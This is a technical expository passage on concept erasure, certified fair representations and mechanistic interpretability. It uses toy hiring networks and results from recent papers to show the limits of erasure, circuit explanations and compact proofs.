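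Three recent methods try to approximate independence. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) train a projection to make the groups' distributions match. They choose how many dimensions to keep, then reduce a distance between the distributions that is zero only if the distributions are identical. The method assumes that all information about the attribute lies in a linear subspace that a projection can remove. Keeping fewer dimensions erases more of the attribute but also more of everything else, and no single number suits every case. Training makes the distributions only approximately equal and can leave their means different, so one version of the method runs LEACE first. Saillenfest and Lemberger report a moderate loss of performance in classifiers that use the projected representations.

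Some earlier methods computed many nonlinear features from the representation and then erased the attribute linearly from those features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this protects only against predictors that are linear in the chosen features. Their method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to reduce HSIC, which is computed by comparing a table of how similar each pair of people's representations are with a table of whether each pair shares a group. For suitable similarity measures, HSIC is zero exactly when the representation and the attribute are independent.

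That equivalence holds for the true distribution, but Obliviator works with a sample, so it relies on the assumption that any remaining dependence is smooth enough to detect in the sample. It also has to balance erasure against usefulness, and because this optimisation may not find the best solution, it edits the representation gradually over several rounds. Akbari and colleagues found that representations from more capable language models lose less of their usefulness during erasure.

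*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves when an eraser of this kind keeps as much information as possible. The method trains an encoder to produce X′ from X, and a decoder to rebuild X from X′ and the person's group. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between X′ and the group. If reconstruction is perfect and X′ is independent of the group, then X′ keeps exactly H(X | A) bits, the most that any eraser could. Intuitively, X′ must still contain whatever the decoder needs besides the group to rebuild X.

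The theorem assumes that the representation combines the group with other content that is independent of it. This is a strong assumption for hiring, where work history or education may well differ between groups. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that if the two are entangled, no method can erase the group and keep all the other content. In their simulations, small violations of the assumption did little harm. The theorem also describes an ideal encoder and does not guarantee that training will find one.

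They measured the cost on the same kind of biographies that Belrose and colleagues used. The table gives the accuracy with which classifiers could still predict profession when both methods had reduced gender prediction to about the same level:

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
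| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The higher figures for Obliviator come mostly from a version that is also trained on profession labels, which the newer method doesn't need. For BERT, a gender accuracy of 56% is about what guessing would achieve. Belrose and colleagues got 79.3% accuracy for profession on unedited BERT representations, so near-complete erasure may now lower profession accuracy by only around five points, although the two studies may have trained their classifiers differently.

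The low gender accuracy is a behavioural result about the classifiers the researchers trained. A different classifier might predict gender more accurately, and the theorem doesn't rule this out because the trained encoder meets the theorem's conditions only approximately.

### Why erasure does not settle fairness

If erasure succeeded completely, every decision based only on the representation would satisfy demographic parity, because the representation would have the same distribution in both groups. But demographic parity can rule out perfect predictions. It did so for the eight job applicants, because three of the four in group 0 would do the job well, but only one of the four in group 1 would.

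He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a version of this conflict for linear guardedness. Suppose we want a representation to guard the group among applicants who would do the job well, and also among those who wouldn't. Good applicants must then have the same average representation, m₁, in both groups, and the others must have the same average, m₀. The overall averages are

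- group 0: 0.75·m₁ + 0.25·m₀
- group 1: 0.25·m₁ + 0.75·m₀

These differ by 0.5·(m₁ − m₀). To guard the group among all applicants as well, this difference must be zero, so m₁ must equal m₀. But then no linear predictor can tell good applicants from the rest. The same argument applies whenever the attribute and the outcome are associated.

This may help to explain the result on the biographies. LEACE equalised the average representations of men and women over all professions combined, but the gap in recognition is measured within a single profession, where the averages could still differ.

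He and colleagues found the same pattern in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the edited representations did worse at predicting the tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, so an auditor relying on the first comparison could wrongly conclude that the representations revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. They also tried a variant of LEACE that equalises averages within each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE. The variant is not designed to hide what the diagnosis itself suggests about the tube.

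An eraser also depends on the population it was fitted to. The edit (x2/2, x2) works because x2 has zero covariance with the group. If an employer advertises somewhere new and x2 has a covariance of 0.4 with the group among the new applicants, the edited features have covariances of 0.2 and 0.4 with the group. Even within one population, LEACE makes the group averages exactly equal only in the sample used to fit it. A linear probe trained optimally on that sample must therefore score at chance, so, as He and colleagues note, the test provides no evidence about new data.

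Erasing the attribute would prevent some kinds of fairness, such as the employer's adjustment for coaching and the insurer's correction for car colour, which both depend on knowing a person's group. In other cases erasure may be unnecessary, since a network can store an attribute without using it. Simai and colleagues themselves write that concept erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

### Encoders that limit the unfairness of any classifier

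By requiring less than complete erasure, certified encoders can bound the bias of every classifier that uses the representation. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree that sorts people into k cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation, so the representation can take at most k values. A classifier that uses only this representation must treat everyone in a cell alike, so its maximum bias depends on how the groups are distributed across the cells.

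Suppose that there are three cells:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of group 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |

A classifier that favours group 0 as much as possible would hire everyone in cell 1 and nobody in cell 3. The gap in hiring rates is then 20 percentage points, whatever the classifier does with cell 2. No classifier can produce a larger gap from these cells, even if its developer intends to discriminate.

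The general bound on the demographic parity gap Δ of a classifier g is

Δ(g) ≤ 2·BA(h*) − 1

Here h* is the best possible guess of a person's group from the representation, and BA is its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies for the two groups. In the example, the best guess is group 0 in cell 1, group 1 in cell 3 and either group in cell 2. Its balanced accuracy is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, which gives a bound of 0.2.

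The inequality holds for any representation, but nobody can compute h* exactly for the continuous outputs of a neural network. A trained probe may do worse than h*, which would lead the auditor to underestimate the possible bias. With k cells, finding h* only requires knowing the share of each group in each cell. Jovanović and colleagues estimate these shares from data they did not use to build the tree. They calculate confidence intervals for the group shares overall and within each cell, add a margin for the uncertainty about how many people fall in each cell, and divide a total error probability of 5% among these steps. This gives an upper bound on Δ that holds for all classifiers at once with 95% confidence.

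The tree's splits are chosen to separate people with different outcomes but keep the groups mixed, and a parameter sets the balance between these aims. On health records, with age as the sensitive attribute, a small neural network trained on one such tree's cells reached 79.3% accuracy. Its measured gap was 26.2 percentage points, and the certified bound was 39.1. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers on the same cells, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had a larger gap than the neural network, so testing that network alone would have been misleading, but all stayed below 39.1.

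The most accurate trees lower accuracy by at most 1.5 points compared with using the original data, and fairer trees lower it more. One tree for predicting income, with only six cells, had an accuracy of 75.1% and a measured gap of 0.5 points between men and women. People can also read such a tree. For example, one of its cells contains everyone over 24 who has at least a bachelor's degree and works in management, business or science.

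Some of the bounds are too loose to be very useful. When the researchers reused their cells to predict other medical conditions, they could keep the measured gap for one condition below 20 points but could only certify that no classifier's gap would exceed 73 points. The certificate also covers only the population the data came from, and it does not apply if the employer combines the cells with other information, such as the applicant's name. It normally concerns demographic parity, but the same calculation within each true outcome gives a bound for equalized odds.

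This guarantee is not purely analytic by the definition used here, because the shares come from a sample. But the sample is needed only to estimate how the groups are distributed over the cells, and the bound then follows for untested classifiers, including ones not yet built. A developer could in principle obtain such a certificate for a language model by giving its later layers only the cell that a text falls into. That might be enough to sort job applications, but the model could not then answer a question about a particular applicant.

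## When a description of a mechanism is true of the network

A developer who cannot erase an attribute from a network might argue that the network stores the attribute but never uses it. To check this claim about the network's mechanism, an auditor needs a criterion for when a description of a mechanism is correct. Researchers have proposed exact criteria, but several conflicting descriptions of the same network can satisfy them.

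### Storing an attribute and using it

Take the two-neuron hiring network, delete h2, which penalised group 1, and add a neuron that copies the group:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h3 = ReLU(a)
- score = h1 + 0·h3

A probe can predict the group from h3 with 100% accuracy. But h3 has an outgoing weight of zero, so no score depends on it, and the two members of every matched pair get the same score.

Probing is misleading in the opposite direction for the original network, with h1 and h2. If the groups are the same size and x is uniform, the best possible probe of its hidden layer identifies the group correctly only 50.5% of the time, because h2 carries no information about the group unless x is above 0.99. Yet the network halves the score of the best applicant in group 1. An auditor who relied on probes would approve this network, which treats the groups differently, and reject the other network, which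 doesn't.

Researchers used probes heavily between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue what networks store. Barez and colleagues caution that the presence of information in a network supports only limited conclusions. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. To find out whether a network uses a number, we have to change the number and see what happens.

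### Patching activations from one run into another

Activation patching uses two inputs. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records an activation. They then run it on a base input, replace the same activation with the recorded value, and let the later layers compute as usual.

Patching h3 never changes a score. In the original network, suppose the base is the best applicant in group 0, who scores 1, and the source is their match in group 1, whose h2 is 0.01. Patching h2 lowers the base applicant's score to 1 − 50·0.01 = 0.5, so the whole effect of the group comes through h2. If both applicants have x = 0.8 instead, h2 is zero in both runs and patching it has no effect. Like other tests, patching shows a component's effect only on the inputs tested.

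A patch can also put the network in a state that no input produces. If we patch h2 = 0.01 into a run on an applicant from group 0 with x = 0.2, the score is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, although a verifier can prove that no applicant gets a negative score. Some researchers instead replace activations with zero or an average. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that critics consider zero arbitrary, since the network may never have produced that value during training.

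### Agreement under intervention

Patching can show that a component matters, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction compares the network with a human-readable algorithm and requires the two to respond to interventions in the same way. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one. An intervention changes some of the rules, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value.

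Two maps connect the network M to the algorithm M*. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I))

for every intervention I that ω covers. Solve gives the states that satisfy all the rules. The equation means that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. The maps must also cover all of the algorithm's states and permitted interventions, and if one intervention contains another, so must their translations. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own separate set of neurons.

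For a small case, return to the employer who adds 2 points to test scores in group 1. Suppose that the employer now also rates interviews, and a network combines the test score t, group a and interview rating i:

- n1 = ReLU(t + 2a)
- n2 = ReLU(i)
- score = n1 + n2

Two algorithms give everyone the correct score. "Adjust first" computes T = t + 2a and then T + i. "Adjust last" computes U = t + i and then U + 2a.

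To test "adjust first", let τ take the value of T from n1, and let ω map "set n1 to c" to "set T to c". After this intervention, the network and the algorithm both give a score of c + i. This is true for every c and every applicant, so the equation holds. For example, Dot is in group 0 and has a test score of 5 and an interview rating of 4, so her score is 9. Replacing her n1 with Cem's value of 7 raises her score to 11, and the algorithm also gives 11 when T is set to 7.

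"Adjust last" fails because the hidden layer doesn't determine U. Cem scored 7 in group 0 and Gus scored 5 in group 1. If both get 4 for the interview, their activations are identical (n1 = 7 and n2 = 4), but U is 11 for Cem and 9 for Gus. No test of outputs could distinguish the two algorithms.

For larger networks, researchers sample interventions instead of checking all of them. They patch activations between pairs of inputs in the network, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and measure how often the two outputs agree. This rate is called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

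A description can have a high IIA and still omit what an auditor is looking for. Suppose someone describes the original hiring network as "score = x" and reads x from h1. If we patch h1 between random applicants, the description is wrong only when the base applicant is in group 1 and has x above 0.99. Its IIA is therefore 99.5%, even though it leaves out the group.

### Two circuits for the same output

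*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* contains a six-node network for which two very different descriptions are both perfectly accurate. The network's inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and ⊕ means XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 | x1 |
| v3 | x1 |
| v4 | x1 ⊕ x2 |
| v5 | x1 ⊕ x2 |
| v6 | x2 ⊕ x2 = 0 |

The output combines all six nodes with XOR, and everything cancels except x2. Node v1 alone gives x2, and so do v2 and v4 together, because x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2. Both circuits match the network on all four inputs, and they share no nodes.

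Suppose that x1 is an applicant's group and x2 records whether they have a required licence. An auditor would conclude from the first circuit that the network doesn't use the group, and from the second that it brings the group into the calculation and then cancels it out. Deleting either circuit makes the output 0 for everyone, so deletion doesn't help to choose between them.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

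The six-node example was designed to be ambiguous, but trained networks have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these circuits, they counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. There were 536 on average, and 45,543 in total.

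They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry its intermediate steps. They tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas they considered and found 159 placements with a perfect IIA, including some for each formula.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers counted only the sparser circuits. The median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

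It is unclear how far this applies to large models. An XOR network has only four basic inputs, so many descriptions can match it by coincidence. A wrong description of a language model has far more chances to fail. Training a network to compute several gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

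Researchers have reported similar findings in other models. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same language model behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and gave inconsistent but apparently valid explanations of the same model.

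### Alignment maps that do the network's work

In the employer's network, we could read T directly from one neuron. Large networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first transform a layer's activations with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. They swap some of the transformed numbers between two runs, then use φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains φ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. It normally allows only orthogonal maps, which rotate or reflect the activations.

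With more freedom, φ can make a false description pass. Suppose we add a neuron n3 = ReLU(a) to the employer's network, with an outgoing weight of zero. The score is still n1 + n2, but the hidden layer now determines U:

U = n1 + n2 − 2·n3

Let φ map the three activations to U, n2 and n3. If we set U to u and apply φ⁻¹, n1 becomes u − n2 + 2·n3, and the score is u + 2a. "Adjust last" predicts this score, although the network still adjusts first. The prediction succeeds because φ⁻¹ copies the group from the unused neuron into n1, which the network never does. No orthogonal map can make "adjust last" pass here.

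Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result for the case where φ can be any invertible function. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some φ makes them agree under every interchange intervention. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
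- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Without n3, the employer's network violates the second assumption because Cem and Gus have the same activations. This violation allowed us to refute "adjust last". Language models probably satisfy the assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely do, if we ignore rounding.

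They also trained nonlinear maps to see whether the problem arises in practice. In one task, a small network receives four lists of numbers and must decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. For the algorithm that checks the two equalities separately, linear maps gave a much lower IIA in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held these intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80% even when the network had random weights.

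The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The model read a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and had to supply the name "Juana". Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. Yet nonlinear maps perfectly aligned untrained models of every size with an algorithm for the task. For the largest model, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only after full training.

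For one algorithm for the first task, IIA never rose much above 50% with any kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map. They prove only that a suitable φ exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. But they measured IIA on examples not used in training, so the maps they did learn worked for new inputs of the same kind.

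### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

A natural way to choose among valid circuits is to prefer the smallest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four meanings of "minimal", which it illustrates with the six-node network:

| Type of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one node is impossible to remove on its own | v1 to v5 |
| Locally minimal | every node is impossible to remove on its own | v1, v2, v3 |
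| Subset-minimal | no set of nodes can be removed | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no circuit with fewer nodes works | v1 |

A binary search from Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham's work on the complexity of circuit discovery finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of checks that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. For a locally minimal circuit, the number of checks grows with the square of the size. Removing nodes one at a time reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding nodes to a valid circuit never breaks it. The six-node network doesn't meet this condition, because v1 is a valid circuit on its own but v1 and v2 together are not.

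The smallest circuit is much harder to find. A network with 100 components has about 10³⁰ possible circuits, too many to try, and no shortcut is likely to work for every network. Suppose, as a simple case, that each hidden neuron is active for certain applicants, and the network rejects anyone who activates at least one. A circuit makes the same decisions if everyone the full network rejects activates at least one of the circuit's neurons. Finding the smallest such circuit is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. We can turn any set-cover problem into a network of this kind, so finding the smallest circuit is also NP-hard, like verifying ReLU networks.

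This is again a result about the worst case, so it doesn't mean that the networks people train are hard cases or that good approximations are hard to find. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computation grows only as about the square of the number of locations it examines. This is compatible with the hardness result because a fast method need not return the smallest circuit.

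A proposed circuit is also easy to check on a fixed list of inputs, but checking it over a continuous range of inputs is a verification query, which can itself be hard.

An auditor may not want the smallest circuit. In the six-node network, that circuit is v1, which leaves out every node that handles the group. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations, and ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. In their experiments, sparsity did not single out one explanation.

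### Rules a certifier could adopt

One response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no one had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks can, and researchers disagree about whether a model trained on the board game Othello does. Sutter and colleagues think there is already strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

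A certifier could fix the permitted maps in advance, so that a developer can't choose one after seeing the results. It could also repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the search succeeds equally well on the copy, the result probably comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned. These rules are more useful for showing that a network computes something than for showing that it doesn't, because if no linear map can recover the group, the network might still use it in a nonlinear form.

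Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a valid explanation must concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make testable predictions. A probe result traces no causal chain, so a certifier could reject it as an explanation. But both circuits in the six-node network seem to meet all four conditions. To choose between valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare qualities such as simplicity, for which they give three measures: the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that generates the description. These measures can rank explanations differently, so the certifier would have to pick one, as with definitions of fairness.

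Others see no need for a single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it helps predict or control the network. Defenders of distributed alignment search gave a similar answer to critics who argued that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways. This standard is reasonable when a certificate concerns only the network's behaviour and the explanation merely helps to prove the guarantee. But if a certificate is meant to guarantee that the network doesn't use the group, two accepted explanations could contradict each other about whether it does.

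A stricter rule requires an explanation to predict things its author has not yet seen. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value "fruitfulness", the probability an explanation assigns to data unavailable when it was proposed. Testing on new inputs alone isn't enough, though, because both circuits in the six-node network predict every output correctly.

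Predictions about changes to the network can expose what a circuit leaves out. If a circuit is the whole mechanism, deleting a component outside it should not change the output. The circuit consisting of v1 fails this test because deleting v2 changes the output to x1 ⊕ x2, which reverses the decision for everyone in group 1. The circuit consisting of v2 and v4 also fails, because deleting v1 makes the output 0 for everyone. Each circuit can reproduce the output, but neither fully explains how the network produces it. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar standard, under which an explanation must give a causal reason for excluding a component.

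A certifier could apply this rule by having the developer submit a description before the certifier chooses the edits. This would quickly catch a description like "v1 alone" in a network with six nodes. In a large network, the certifier could try only a small fraction of the possible edits. If 300 randomly chosen edits all turned out as predicted, the certifier could say with 95% confidence only that the description is wrong for at most about 1% of such edits.

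## Proofs that rest on an explanation of the mechanism

We can judge an explanation of a mechanism by the proofs it makes possible. If we know how a network computes its answers, we should be able to prove things about it without checking every input. A wrong or incomplete explanation should lead to a long proof or a weak conclusion. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned this idea into a method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

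The two-neuron hiring network shows how an explanation can shorten a proof. Suppose the employer records x to three decimal places, so there are 1,001 possible matched pairs. To prove by brute force that the gap within a pair never exceeds 0.5, we would have to run the network 2,002 times. But if we know from the weights that the group affects the score only through h2, and that h2 never falls as x rises, we only need to calculate the gap at x = 1.

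### A verifier that takes an explanation as input

Gross and colleagues write a program C that reads a network's weights and returns a number. They also prove, once and for all, that this number is never higher than the true average performance of any network M with the same architecture:

C(M) ≤ E[f(l, M(t))]

Here t is an input, l is its correct label, and f scores the network's output. In the experiments, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so C returns a lower bound on accuracy. The full proof for a particular network consists of the general argument and a record of C running on that network's weights. The proof's length therefore depends mainly on how much computation C needs.

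Two such programs need no explanation. One always returns 0, which is a true but useless bound. The other runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy, which takes too long for any realistic network. A good explanation should allow a program that returns a useful bound with much less computation than running every input.

Because the explanation may be wrong, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) requires that the verifier's bound never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever explanation someone submits. The verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network that is easy to analyse, then calculates how far the real network can depart from it.

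A bad explanation weakens the result but can't make it false. If someone submitted the explanation "score = x" for the hiring network, the verifier would find from the weights that the real score is never above x and never more than 0.5 below it. It could still prove that no matched pair has a gap above 0.5. It couldn't prove that the gap is zero up to x = 0.99, because the explanation leaves out h2.

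### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on 151 small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, no feed-forward layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, they are correct on 99.92% of inputs.

The attention head assigns a weight to each of the four numbers and adds up their contributions in proportion to these weights. The network's QK circuit sets the weights, and its OV circuit determines what each number contributes to the output. A direct path also carries the last number to the output.

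The attention weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, almost regardless of the last number in the list. The OV circuit mostly copies, so each number raises the score of the same number in the output. The direct path and the order of the list have little effect.

Given the list 30, 31, 28, 12 and typical values, the head gives 76% of its attention to 31, 22% to 30 and 2% to 28. Copying raises a number's own score about 21.7 above the others, so 31 leads 30 by roughly 21.7 · (0.76 − 0.22) = 11.7. The direct path usually changes a score by only about 2.5, too little to reverse the order.

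This describes the typical case, but a proof has to cover all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists. The brute-force proof runs the model on each one, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

The first shortcut uses the fact that contributions add up. Suppose the largest and last numbers together give the right answer a lead of m over some wrong answer, and the other two numbers add u and v to this lead. (These are the contributions before the head scales its weights to sum to 1, which doesn't affect which answer leads.) If we replaced the number that adds v with a copy of the one that adds u, the lead would be m + 2u. If we did the reverse, it would be m + 2v. If both of these leads are positive, so is their average, m + u + v, which is the lead for the original list.

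The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of a largest, a last and a third number. To avoid checking every order, the proof assumes the least favourable one. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and certifies an accuracy of 95.3%.

Shorter proofs can't even go through all combinations of three numbers. Because small numbers get little attention, the researchers group all third numbers far enough below the largest and assume each does as much harm as the worst in the group. They also find the direct path's most harmful effect once and use it for every list.

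Minimising each part separately can greatly reduce the accuracy we can certify. Suppose the lead is the sum of two terms, y and z − y, with y between 0 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. The sum is z, so it is never below −1. But the separate minimums are 0 and −11, which give a lower bound of only −11. The researchers avoid this by averaging the second term over z, which gives −y, and moving that average into the first term, where it cancels the y. This step raises the certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

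Another shortcut uses the structure of the attention scores. The scores for all pairs of numbers form a 64 × 64 table, and one pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, accounts for nearly all of it. By the usual measure, this pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next. The proof can therefore use this pattern and bound the effect of the rest.

The table gives averages over the 151 models:

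| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Use only the main attention pattern and bound the rest | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the rest | 2²² | 28.4% |
| Simplify the direct path as well as attention | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
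| Use the cheapest bound on attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The proofs in the lower rows rely on more of the explanation, but at this size they save hardly any computation. All of them still multiply out the matrices of the OV circuit. Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten that part, partly, they think, because they don't understand how the model copies 64 different numbers through a representation with only 32 dimensions.

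The results support using proofs to grade explanations. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be better for models whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern, which are the models the explanation fits best. However, the shorter proofs are weak as certificates, because they can guarantee only that a model is at least 70% accurate when it is actually right 99.9% of the time.

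### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle. An explanation never matches a network exactly, and the remaining error looks like noise. The noise may be harmless in practice, but without knowing how the errors in different components combine, one has to assume in the proof that they combine in the worst way.

Suppose 100 components each add an error of +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are unrelated, most errors cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. In the worst case, the total is 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost always answer correctly, but the proof fails because it must allow for the worst case.

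The researchers ran into this problem even in a one-layer model, where the table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Approximating the product by its main pattern gives a small error. They also tried approximating each matrix separately, which would take less computation, and assumed the worst about how the errors combined. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee on accuracy was worthless.

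They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up across a network's layers. If so, proofs for deep networks would stay either long or weak even with better interpretability. One response is to estimate typical behaviour instead of trying to prove guarantees about the worst case.

### Combining rearrangements of five objects

Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare rival explanations of the same kind of network. The network has one hidden layer, receives two rearrangements of five objects, and has to output the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. Mathematicians call the set of these rearrangements, combined in this way, the group S₅. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, so the network has 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

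Two earlier teams had published inconsistent explanations of how the network performs this task. According to one, the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. According to the other, each neuron sorts the rearrangements into classes called cosets and responds the same way to every member of a class.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. In a typical case, the network uses five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of the objects rearranges these vectors. Each neuron works with one pair of vectors, and a complete circuit has neurons for all 25 pairs. If a network followed this scheme exactly, the right answer would win by the same margin for every input, so a single run would be enough to check all 14,400 inputs.

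The verifier counts an input as proved correct if this ideal network's lead is larger than the maximum possible difference between its scores and the real network's.

The verifier certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The difference grows with the size of the group, because the computation required rises with the cube of the number of elements for brute force and only with the square for the proof. The bound was zero for about half of the networks. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks actually departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the pairs. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks without such defects.

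The coset explanation gave a bound of zero for every network. Its proposers had tested it by intervening on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the explanation cannot fit, and the results still supported it, so the attempt at a proof had exposed a gap that the interventions did not.

A failed proof is weaker evidence about an explanation than a successful one, because whoever translates the explanation into a verifier may make unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have done this with the coset explanation, which does describe real properties of the neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider compact proofs promising, because the method accounts for many qualities of a good explanation. Jaburi is not a neutral judge, since he helped start the work on S₅.

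### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The transformers that find the largest number have no ReLU neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. The model adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59. The trained models answer correctly for all 3,481 pairs.

Earlier researchers had worked out that the model turns each number a into an angle ka, for a few values of k that are multiples of 2π/59. Averaging the two inputs produces the angle k(a + b)/2, and the neurons double it. But those researchers had confirmed the doubling only by running the neurons on every input. Yip and colleagues explain it with an integral over φ from −π to π:

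∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve on the left-hand side, so together the neurons approximate the integral. The formula requires each neuron's output angle to be twice its input angle, which is almost exactly true in the trained weights.

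To bound the error, Yip and colleagues first split ReLU(z) into z/2 and |z|/2. The first term is linear and easy to describe compactly. The curve for the second term has a slope of at most 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's φ, the height of its rectangle is wrong by at most 2d. Adding up these errors takes one pass over the neurons, and the resulting bound holds for every a, b and c.

For the four values of k that the main model uses, the actual error was 3% to 5% of the average size of the integral, and the proved bound was 48% to 70%. Errors from rectangles that are too wide partly cancel errors from nearby rectangles that are too narrow, but the researchers don't know how to calculate this effect efficiently. The bound applies to the error in what the neurons compute, not to how often the model answers correctly.

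Yip and colleagues also trained models from 150 other random starting points. In 100 of the 151 models, every neuron used the same k for its input and its output. These 100 models gave 358 pairs of model and k, and the actual errors were below 10% in 82% of the pairs. In that 82%, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method.

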